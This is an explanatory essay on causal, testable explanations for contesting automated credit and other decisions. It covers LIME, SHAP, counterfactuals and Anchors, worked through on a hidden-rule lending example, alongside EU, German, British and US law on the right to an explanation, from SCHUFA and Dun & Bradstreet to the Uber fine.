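# Causal explanations with statistical guarantees for contesting automated decisions

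## Automated decisions and what an explanation of them should do

An automated decision is one that an organisation makes about a person by running a computer model on recorded facts about them. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort job applicants, and courts in several American states use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The decision maker is the organisation that runs the model and is responsible for the result, and the affected person is the person the decision is about. People who receive a bad result often want to know why, and some want to challenge it. European data protection law gives them at least some basis for doing so. An explanation meant to support a challenge must meet a higher standard than one that only satisfies curiosity. It must identify what actually produced the decision, and someone must be able to say how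 likely the explanation is to be wrong.

A model here is a function that takes a list of values and returns an output. Each value, called a feature, is one recorded fact about the person, such as income or the number of missed payments. Most of the models discussed here come from supervised learning. Engineers give a computer many past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and the computer searches for the function that predicts those outcomes with the least error. The engineers then test the function on cases that were not used in training.

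The output is often a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the decision maker sets a threshold to turn it into a decision. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021), a University of Oxford doctoral thesis, uses the example of "Ruth", whose record comes from a public German credit dataset and who applies to an imaginary bank. The bank lends to anyone with a score of 0.74 or more, and Ruth's score is just below that. The score and the threshold are separate choices, and someone in Ruth's position could complain about either.

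A black-box model is a model whose inner workings the person asking about it cannot see or cannot understand. Some models are black boxes because they are kept secret. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending within two years. The tool labelled Eric Loomis high risk, and he argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the proprietary data and algorithm in court. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017, as Watson recounts.

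The other reason is complexity, which disclosure does not remove. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, note that a model's internal state may consist of millions of interdependent values, so a person who received all of them would not understand the model any better. Even a linear regression, which many people consider inherently easy to understand, becomes too hard to follow once it has a few dozen features. But a useful model can be simple. Watson reproduces a short list of if-then rules that predicts reoffending better than COMPAS on the same Florida data.

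### A lender with a hidden rule

A lender might give each applicant up to three marks, one each for low income, arrears (missed payments on earlier debts) and a flagged postcode (an address in an area the lender regards as risky). The score is the number of marks and the threshold is two, so the lender refuses anyone with two or more marks and lends to everyone else.

One applicant has all three marks, and the lender refuses her. Unlike the reader, she doesn't know the rule. She has only a letter of refusal and whatever explanation the lender chooses to send with it. The model is a black box to her only because the rule is secret, since anyone who saw it could apply it in their head.

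Four of the eight possible combinations of marks lead to refusal. The applicant has three marks, and removing any one leaves two, which is enough for the lender to refuse her. Even if she proved that the arrears entry belonged to a stranger with a similar name, she would still be refused.

Some of the arithmetic below needs an assumption about the lender's other applicants. Suppose that half of them have low incomes, half have arrears, half live in flagged postcodes, and the three marks occur independently of one another. All eight combinations are then equally common and the lender refuses half of all applicants. (In life, low income and arrears tend to go together, which causes trouble for several methods.)

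### What four common methods would tell her

LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and Anchors all work by feeding the model inputs and recording its outputs, without looking at its code. The applicant could not do this herself without access to the lender's system, so in practice the lender, an expert or a regulator would have to run the method for her.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, produces a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in the model's output. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record by switching features off, submits them to the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which copies closer to the original record count for more. Since the lender's rule treats the three marks alike, they would receive equal weights towards refusal. Each weight is 0.5 if all eight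 combinations count equally, and about 0.44 if every mark switched off halves a copy's influence. The user can also cap the number of features shown. A cap of two would leave one of the applicant's three marks out of the explanation, although it plays the same part in the rule as the other two.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is also a feature attribution. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the output for this person and the average output. The average depends on a reference distribution, the distribution from which an explanation method draws values for the features it does not hold fixed. Here that is the lender's pool of applicants, half of whom are refused. Fixing low income raises the probability of refusal from 1/2 to 3/4,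 fixing arrears as well raises it to 1, and fixing the postcode then adds nothing. The postcode adds nothing only because it is fixed last, so SHAP averages each mark's contribution over all six orders in which the three marks can be fixed. Each mark gets 1/6, and together they add up to the difference between 1/2 and 1.

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In 2018, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed finding one by searching for an input that gets the desired output and lies as close as possible to the real record, using a measure of distance that favours changing few features. For this applicant, no single change is enough. The three nearest alternatives each remove two marks: income and arrears, income and postcode, or arrears and postcode. "We would have lent to you if your income had not been low and you had had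 no arrears" is accurate, but it leaves out the postcode. Watson warns that when several explanations are available, a decision maker acting in bad faith can pick whichever makes it look best.

Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, outputs a rule that links a set of conditions the applicant meets to the decision. The rule's precision is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in the rule are fixed and the rest are drawn from the reference distribution. Its coverage is the proportion of cases to which it applies. "Low income, therefore refusal" has a precision of 3/4 and covers half of the applicants, while "Low income and arrears, therefore refusal" has a precision of 1 and covers a quarter. The user sets a minimum precision, and the software looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet it. If the user requires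 95%, the applicant will receive a rule containing two marks, but which two is again arbitrary.

### Contesting, recourse and justification

How the applicant should interpret these answers depends on what she wants to do. She may want to contest the past decision, which means challenging it as wrong and seeking its reversal, or she may want recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to get a better decision in future. Mittelstadt and colleagues express these two concerns as questions an affected person might ask: whether the treatment was fair, and what to do differently next time.

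The same set of numbers can serve these purposes very differently, as Ruth's case shows. Watson computed a variant of SHAP that compares her with successful applicants of similar demographic background. The length of the loan she asked for, about double the average in that group, counted against her (a value of −0.115). The amount, although above average, helped slightly (+0.061). Watson advises her to ask for a shorter loan, which is sound advice for recourse. But her age has the largest negative value, −0.168. She can't change her age, so a list of useful tips would omit it, while someone preparing a discrimination complaint would start with it.

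The loan applicant faces the same choice between changing her circumstances and contesting the decision. Clearing the arrears and earning more would get her a loan, if she could do both, but advising her to do so assumes that the refusal was right. If the arrears are not hers, or if the lender should not be using postcodes, she needs to know how the lender used those facts when it made the decision.

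Justifying the model as a whole is another separate task. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown's distinction between an explanation, which describes how the system arrived at a prediction, and a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. An account of one decision describes one small region of the model's behaviour and, as Mittelstadt and colleagues stress, is no evidence that the model is acceptable overall.

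Evidence about the whole model is just as poor a substitute for an explanation of one decision. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for some 12,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be mislabelled as high risk. The firm that made COMPAS replied that equal error rates are the wrong measure of fairness and that the tool satisfied a different definition. That dispute matters a great deal for whether courts should use the tool, but Loomis could not have learned from either side's statistics why he received his score.

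### Causal, pragmatic and severely tested

Watson reviewed the available methods and concluded that explanations of model outputs must be causal, pragmatic and severely tested. He takes these demands from older work in the philosophy of science and argues that builders of explanation software had largely ignored them.

A challenger needs a causal explanation because a complaint about a feature goes nowhere if that feature merely happened to accompany the refusal. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the standard illustration in 1971. John Jones takes birth control pills, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and so John Jones does not become pregnant. Every statement is true and the conclusion follows, yet the pills explain nothing. Watson's remedy is the interventionist account of causation, on which X is a cause of Y if setting X to a different value from outside, and leaving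 alone everything that X does not itself affect, would change Y or its probability. The lender may well refuse tenants more often than homeowners, since tenants tend to have lower incomes. An analyst with a spreadsheet of past decisions could find that pattern and report it. Anyone who could edit the applicant's record and run the model again would find that her tenancy makes no difference, because it is not in the rule. (Whether one is changing an entry in a record or something in the person's life is a further matter, and it affects the answer.)

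A refused loan applicant needs a pragmatic explanation, one that answers her own question, because a true answer to a different question may not address her complaint. Watson follows Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, and that the context determines what the asker wants to know. By default, LIME and SHAP explain how a person's result differs from the average, but the applicant may instead want to know why the lender refused her and accepted a neighbour with the same income, or whether postcode affects the decision at all.

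People who can choose their own questions may keep choosing until they get the answer they like. Watson considers this objection to his own method. He replies that the data may contain no cases that fit a convenient comparison, and that where there are only a few, the estimates will be too unstable to pass a proper test. He adds that an applicant and a bank manager may disagree about which comparison is fair, so each should declare the choice openly and let the other criticise it. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on both sides being able to see the data.

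She needs a severely tested explanation because the lender can otherwise dismiss hers as a fluke, or offer its own without putting it to a test it could fail. According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who developed the idea of severe testing, a result supports a claim only if the test would very likely have exposed the claim had it been false. Watson adapts her example of a traveller who weighs himself and a book on two different scales before and after a holiday. Both scales show that he has gained ten pounds and that the book still weighs exactly one pound. Faulty scales would probably have disagreed with each other or got the book's weight wrong, so he has good reason to believe them. Statisticians measure the quality of a test by its type I error rate, which is the chance of reporting an effect that is absent, and its power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that is present.

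The lender's rule shows how a test can look fair but have no power. Suppose the lender denies that postcodes play any part and offers to prove it by changing the postcode on the applicant's record and running the model again. The result is still a refusal, but it would be one whether or not the rule used postcodes, because her other two marks are enough. The same test on somebody with exactly one other mark would change the decision. In 2021 Watson found that the most popular explanation software did not report how often its output would be wrong. He named Anchors as one of a few exceptions, since its precision figure is at least a claim that somebody can check.

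Even perfect precision guarantees only that the explanation is reliable, not that the decision is right. "Low income and arrears, therefore refusal" has a precision of 1 for this lender because it refuses every applicant with those two factors, whatever their postcode. The rule is equally reliable if the arrears entry is false, if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full, or if the law forbids the lender to use one of those factors. With the guarantee, the applicant can state firmly what the lender did, but she still has to show that the lender was wrong to do it.

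## What the law lets people know and challenge

The refused loan applicant cannot inspect the lender's model, so what she learns about the refusal depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A decision maker may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give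 their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the regulation does not define. A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

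Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They pointed out that the same phrase occurs in Articles 13 and 14, which list what an organisation must tell people around the time it obtains their data. There is usually no decision to explain at that stage, so the phrase could only refer to how the system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest. The EU's highest court settled most of this dispute in two cases about credit scores.

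### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private credit agency with data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. It sells banks and other firms a score that estimates how likely a person is to pay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and demanded that it erase entries she believed were false. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

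If SCHUFA was right about this, it owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if no affected person objects.

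The same reasoning would apply if the lender in the loan example bought its count of marks from an outside firm and refused everyone with two or more marks. The firm would owe the applicant an explanation even though it had never dealt with her.

### What counts as meaningful information

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of what it had told the operator.

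An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had told a woman too little about how it had scored her, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the firm had done enough. She went back to court, which appointed an expert to determine what the firm had to disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to provide the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

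The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The firm has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, and a complex model does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The judges reasoned that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. Like Wachter and her co-authors, they read Article 15 together with Articles 13 and 14, but they reached the opposite conclusion.

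They also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Its usefulness depends on which variations the lender reports, as the loan applicant's case shows. The lender could tell her truthfully that no change to any single entry would have got her the loan, and she would learn almost nothing. If it reported the three pairs of changes that would have worked, she could reconstruct most of the rule.

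She would also learn that the lender used her postcode, since the explanation must let her understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary for journalists, adds that she must understand how the lender used them. The judgment mentions only which data at that point, but the lender must also explain its procedure, and that would be hard to do without saying something about how it used the data.

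An error in the data is easier to deal with. The opening words of Article 15 entitle people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 entitles them to have mistakes in it corrected. If the arrears belong to somebody else, the applicant can find this out without understanding the model.

Checking the explanation is much harder. The Austrian judges had asked whether the information must let a person verify that the decision was really based on it, warning that a firm could otherwise give incorrect information. The CJEU replied that the firm must explain what it actually did, and that Dun & Bradstreet must account for the difference between the two results. But it did not adopt the expert's list or grant a general right to the material needed for a check. A customer who doubts the explanation she gets has to persuade an authority or a court to look into it.

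### Secrecy and the German cases of 2026

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported it, since it generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the affected person may see. (Technical ways of checking a model without revealing it are a separate subject.)

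German courts have since applied this to SCHUFA. According to slides by Blasek (2025), the agency used to give people a general account of its method, such as the words "logistic regression", and a base score, such as 99.62%, without indicating which entries counted or how much. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth decided that such an answer is insufficient. According to the official summary of LG Bayreuth (2025), the explanation must cover which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and the agency cannot withhold it as a business secret. The higher regional court in Dresden reached a similar result in October 2025, in four cases brought by people who had asked SCHUFA for an explanation in 2023.

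SCHUFA appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which set the Dresden judgments aside on 21 October 2026. It did so because the right in Article 15(1)(h) depends on an automated decision with significant effects, and the Dresden judges had not established that the scores had disadvantaged the four claimants in any way. The quality of SCHUFA's explanations had little to do with the ruling.

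This is hard for a claimant to prove, because only the bank knows why it turned somebody down. In an earlier ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), a Bavarian appeal court put the whole burden of proof on the affected person, reasoning that the credit agency does not know why its customers make their decisions either. But the Federal Court requires claimants to show only that a contract fell through at around the time of SCHUFA's report, as Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) explains. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, adds that the court's written reasons name six higher regional courts that had demanded too much.

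The claimants had more success over the explanation. The letters SCHUFA sent them in 2023 contained their stored data, the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or recent credit applications. The Federal Court agreed with the Dresden court that this was not enough, Reuters reports. It also rejected the general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score decided whether somebody got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another, according to Rijo. The judges were less sure that the right covers the base score, which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

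The four cases are back in Dresden, where the judges still have to decide how far the explanation must go, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf*, so neither side has fully won yet. The ruling may also have limited practical importance because it concerns SCHUFA's old scores. In March 2026, according to Mondaq, the agency introduced a score from 0 to 999 that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and that consumers can recalculate themselves. From 20 November 2026, a German law will also require SCHUFA to explain its calculations, whether or not the person lost a contract.

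### Uber and the missing human

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it blocked drivers' accounts, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated on the case, traces it to a complaint that a human rights association filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions, which stopped the drivers from earning money on the platform.

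The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers when automated systems made these decisions, as Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports. Uber has appealed, so the findings may be overturned.

The case shows that a decision can be unlawful even if nobody knows whether it was correct. The authority objected to the procedure, and it could do so without establishing whether any driver had committed fraud. Drivers who want to clear their names still need to know what information counted against them in the system.

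An employer or lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each result. According to the National Law Review, a nominal review is unlikely to be enough, and the reviewer needs enough information and authority to depart from the system's recommendation. But if the review is real, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing, and it is doubtful whether the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) still applies.

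### The AI Act and the future of Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that employers use to hire, manage or dismiss staff. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, whether or not a human took the final step. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a person refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

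It is unclear when people can first use Article 86. The Act's original timetable made the article applicable on 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 according to the National Law Review. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so postponing the duties does not automatically postpone the article. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Chapter III defines which systems are high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, and an applicant would be unwise to build a case on this article alone before then.

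Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The proposal would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make automation easier to justify, although people could still contest the result. The existing version was still in force in November 2026, when the law firm Mills & Reeve set out Article 22's three exceptions for clients in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

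### Britain and the United States

Britain has already loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which added organisations' "legitimate interests" to the grounds for automating significant decisions. The EU does not allow this ground. In exchange, British organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the outcome, including through human review, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The firm doubts that Uber's procedure would have been legal in Britain either.

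American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it required lenders to give reasons long before Article 22 took effect. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not say only that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, and advises against listing more than four.

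The commentary describes how to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest short. In the loan example, those who only just passed have exactly one mark each, split equally among low income, arrears and a flagged postcode. The refused applicant has all three marks, so she is two thirds of a mark worse than this group's average on every factor, and half a mark worse than the average for all applicants. All three reasons tie under either method, so the letter should list them all.

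The letter would tell her about the postcode, which some of the explanation methods would not do. But she would not learn that any two of the marks were enough, and she might conclude that correcting the arrears would get her the loan. The method also works best for models that add up points. If the effect of one factor depends on another, there may be no separate number of points to compare.

Some states have gone beyond credit. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated technology used for significant decisions, such as those on jobs or housing. The rules let people ask a business about the technology's logic and how the business used its output in their case. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

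### A score that nobody could check

A constitutional claim can succeed where no statute covers explanations. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a scoring system that the school district had used to justify dismissals. The software firm SAS calculated the scores, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and kept the equations and source code secret. The district conceded that teachers could not independently verify their scores. Correcting one teacher's data was also difficult, because the district would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for all teachers, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

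The federal court in Texas ruled for the district on several other claims but allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial. Public employees with a protected interest in their jobs are entitled to a fair procedure before they lose them. The judge thought a jury could find the district's procedure unfair because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as nobody could verify them.

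The judge's treatment of secrecy differs from the European one. He accepted that SAS was entitled to protect its method, but held that a public body should stop using a secret algorithm for a purpose if it cannot offer a fair procedure while using it. The teachers did not have to show that any score was wrong, which makes the case attractive to anyone facing an opaque model. But it is a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and the constitutional guarantee binds only public bodies, so it would not help somebody refused by a private bank. The guarantee also did not help Eric Loomis, whose similar complaint about his COMPAS score had failed.

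### Accuracy without an error rate

None of these rules uses the word "causal", but several come close to the idea. A lender that names a factor its model ignored has not explained the procedure it "actually applied", as the GDPR requires, or given its "actual reasons" under Regulation B. The CJEU's suggestion about variations in a person's data comes closest, because a firm can follow it only by working out what the model would have done with different data. But the judges offered this as one acceptable form of explanation, not a requirement. Article 86 of the AI Act, which refers to the "main elements of the decision", is vaguer.

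The law requires even less about the reliability of explanations. The CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that national laws authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors. The German provision quoted in the same judgment allows lenders to use a score only if it rests on a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method". But both requirements concern how an organisation assesses people, and neither obliges it to measure how often its explanations of those assessments are wrong.

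A lender could therefore defend itself in court with the useless postcode test from the loan example. A judge who knew the rule would reject this defence. But no provision requires the lender to report that the test had no power in the applicant's case, so the applicant or her expert has to notice the problem.

### Whether the law should ask for explanations

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen doubt that legislators should demand explanations of black-box models. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), they distinguish between interpretable models, which people can follow directly, and software that explains an opaque model's decisions afterwards. They argue that these later explanations often fail to reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and may be a poor guide to what a person should do next and a poor basis for assigning blame. A law that accepted them would make the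 model seem transparent while leaving it as opaque as before. Babic and Cohen would rather have legislators choose openly between an interpretable model, which may be less accurate, and a black box whose decisions nobody claims to explain.

The CJEU reasoned that people who do not understand why they were refused cannot effectively contest the refusal, so their rights under Article 22 lose much of their purpose. Evidence that a black box is accurate on average does not solve this problem, because the system may still have been wrong about the person refused. A human reviewer who also did not know which facts had led to the refusal would be in much the same position as the applicant.

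This reply shows that people need an explanation, but not that the available software can supply one. Babic and Cohen's criticism is hard to dismiss on that point, because an organisation can send out a plausible explanation without knowing how well it matches the model. The legal standard of what the organisation "actually applied" would exclude a false explanation if somebody could show that it was false. SCHUFA's new score is an example of the alternative Babic and Cohen prefer. It has 12 criteria and a published points system, so a consumer can repeat the calculation and check whether the agency got it right. Many decision makers will keep using models that are too complex for this, and the people they refuse will need another way to find out whether the explanation is true.

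## Causes in the model and causes in the world

A lender can describe its model's calculation correctly and still say something false about the applicant. Suppose it tells her that it refused her loan because of her low income and arrears. If she has never missed a payment and the arrears belong to someone else, the explanation is still true of the record the lender gave its model. Anyone testing a causal explanation has to know whether it is about the model or the person's life.

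The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions for a causal explanation in 2003, and Watson applies them to models. The explanation must cite accurate facts and an at least approximately accurate rule connecting them to the outcome. The rule must predict the actual outcome when the cited features are set to their actual values. It must also correctly predict a different outcome when those features are set to some other values.

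As an account of the lender's model, "low income and arrears" meets these conditions. The lender refuses everyone with both marks, and if somebody removed both from the applicant's record, the one remaining mark would not be enough for a refusal. "Low income" alone fails, because removing that mark changes nothing. (It may still count as a cause in some weaker sense, since any two of her three marks were enough, but that takes a finer definition.)

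### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of equations that record which variables cause which. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) uses the standard definition, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some variables are background conditions that the equations do not explain. Every other variable has an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph. A probability distribution over the background conditions determines the probability of everything else.

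So far the three marks in the loan example have been independent of one another. Suppose instead that low income causes arrears, so that 70% of applicants with low incomes have arrears and 30% of the others do. Half of all applicants still have low incomes, and half still live in flagged postcodes, independently of the other two marks. The causal graph then has an arrow from income to arrears and one from each mark to the decision.

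The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves all other equations unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to be x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x in every case.

The refusal rate among applicants who have no arrears can differ a good deal from the rate if everyone's arrears were cleared. Among applicants who have no arrears, 30% have low incomes, and half of those live in flagged postcodes, so the lender refuses 15% of the group, and P(refusal | no arrears) is 0.15. If a charity paid off everyone's arrears, half of all applicants would still have low incomes, because paying a debt does not raise anyone's income. Half of those would live in flagged postcodes, so the lender would refuse 25% of all applicants, and P(refusal | do(no arrears)) is 0.25. The observed figure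 is lower because applicants who have no arrears are less likely to have low incomes.

### Editing the record and changing the life

A model-level explanation describes how the model's output changes when someone alters its inputs directly. A world-level explanation describes how the decision would change if something in the affected person's life changed, including the effects of that change on other features.

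If we delete only the low-income mark from the applicant's record, her score falls from three to two and the lender still refuses her. If she finds a better-paid job, though, she may use the money to clear her arrears. Suppose 70% of people in her position do so. If she clears them, she loses two marks, her score falls to one, and she gets the loan. Otherwise, the lender refuses her again. Raising her income therefore leads to approval in 70% of cases, although deleting the income mark alone never does.

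She needs the model-level answer to contest the refusal, because EU law requires the lender to explain the procedure it actually applied, and the lender applied its rule to the marks on her record. What she might have done with a higher salary is irrelevant to that explanation. She needs the world-level answer for recourse, because she could wrongly conclude from the model-level answer that a better job wouldn't help.

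A discrimination claim may need evidence about causes both in the model and in the world. If a loan applicant complains that the lender used her postcode, she has to show how the model's output responds to that entry in her record. But she may also complain that the lender's use of postcodes and incomes puts her ethnic group at a disadvantage. The record has no entry for ethnicity, so nobody can investigate this complaint by editing it. She needs evidence of how ethnicity is connected with the facts that the model uses.

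### Three reference distributions

The same distinction affects the choice of reference distribution, from which SHAP draws values for the features it has not yet fixed. This choice made no difference while the three marks were independent, but it matters now that income affects arrears.

The marginal distribution, P(X_R), is the distribution of the remaining features R among all applicants, whatever their values for the fixed features S. The conditional distribution, P(X_R | x_S), is the distribution of R among only the applicants who share the fixed values. The interventional distribution, P(X_R | do(x_S)), is the distribution R would have in the population if somebody had actually set the fixed features to those values.

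For the applicant with three marks, the shares come out as follows.

| Reference distribution | Question it suits | Low income | Arrears | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How does the model respond to entries on a record? | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| Conditional | How does the prediction change when we learn a fact about someone? | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Interventional | How does the prediction change when a fact in someone's life changes? | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.117 |

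Each row still adds up to 0.5. The rows differ because the refusal probability with only one feature fixed depends on the distribution. Fixing low income alone gives a refusal probability of 0.75 under the marginal distribution, where half of the pool has arrears, and 0.85 under the other two, where 70% do. Fixing arrears alone gives 0.85 only under the conditional distribution. People with arrears tend to have low incomes, but having arrears does not lower anyone's income, so the interventional figure stays at 0.75.

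Watson argues that none of the three distributions is best in general. He recommends the marginal distribution to auditors who want to find out what a model has learned. The interventional distribution suits planning and scientific discovery, and the conditional is useful when the causal relationships are unknown but there are enough data to estimate how the features vary together.

### True to the model or true to the data

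Other researchers have taken sides. Several of their papers call the marginal version "interventional" because the analyst intervenes on the model's inputs, which can make the papers confusing to read together.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A function has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. For a person with two 1s the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average. The conditional version gives each input a share of 1/4, so half the credit goes to an input that the function ignores. The marginal version gives the first input 1/2 and the second nothing.

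They argue that a fact about a person and the corresponding entry in the computer are separate variables. Changing an entry does not change the person, so the other entries keep their usual distribution. This calculation requires only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both versions of Shapley values on LendingClub loans. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by each version. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. They present this result as useful to applicants who want to know what to change. But the test changes each feature while leaving the others alone, which real applicants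 often cannot do, so it is better evidence about the model than about recourse.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it creates records of people who could not exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reviews the choices behind these methods, describes how Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland raised this objection in the context of risk management. When features are highly correlated, mixing them freely produces records unlike any in the data, and the model's behaviour on those records can make some attributions implausibly large. This is a serious problem for averages over thousands of artificial records, but it matters less to an applicant who changes one entry on her own record, provided that the edited record could belong to a real person.

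Scientists who study nature through a model have a better reason to prefer the conditional version. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated genes and ignore the rest. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to relevant genes that the model had left out. For a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, it doesn't matter which of them the model used.

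Credit for unused features could also help detect discrimination by proxy. In the same paper, a model predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under the conditional version because it correlates with the inputs. A protected characteristic that a lender had removed from its data could receive credit in the same way. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), some researchers want an attribution method to reveal such indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

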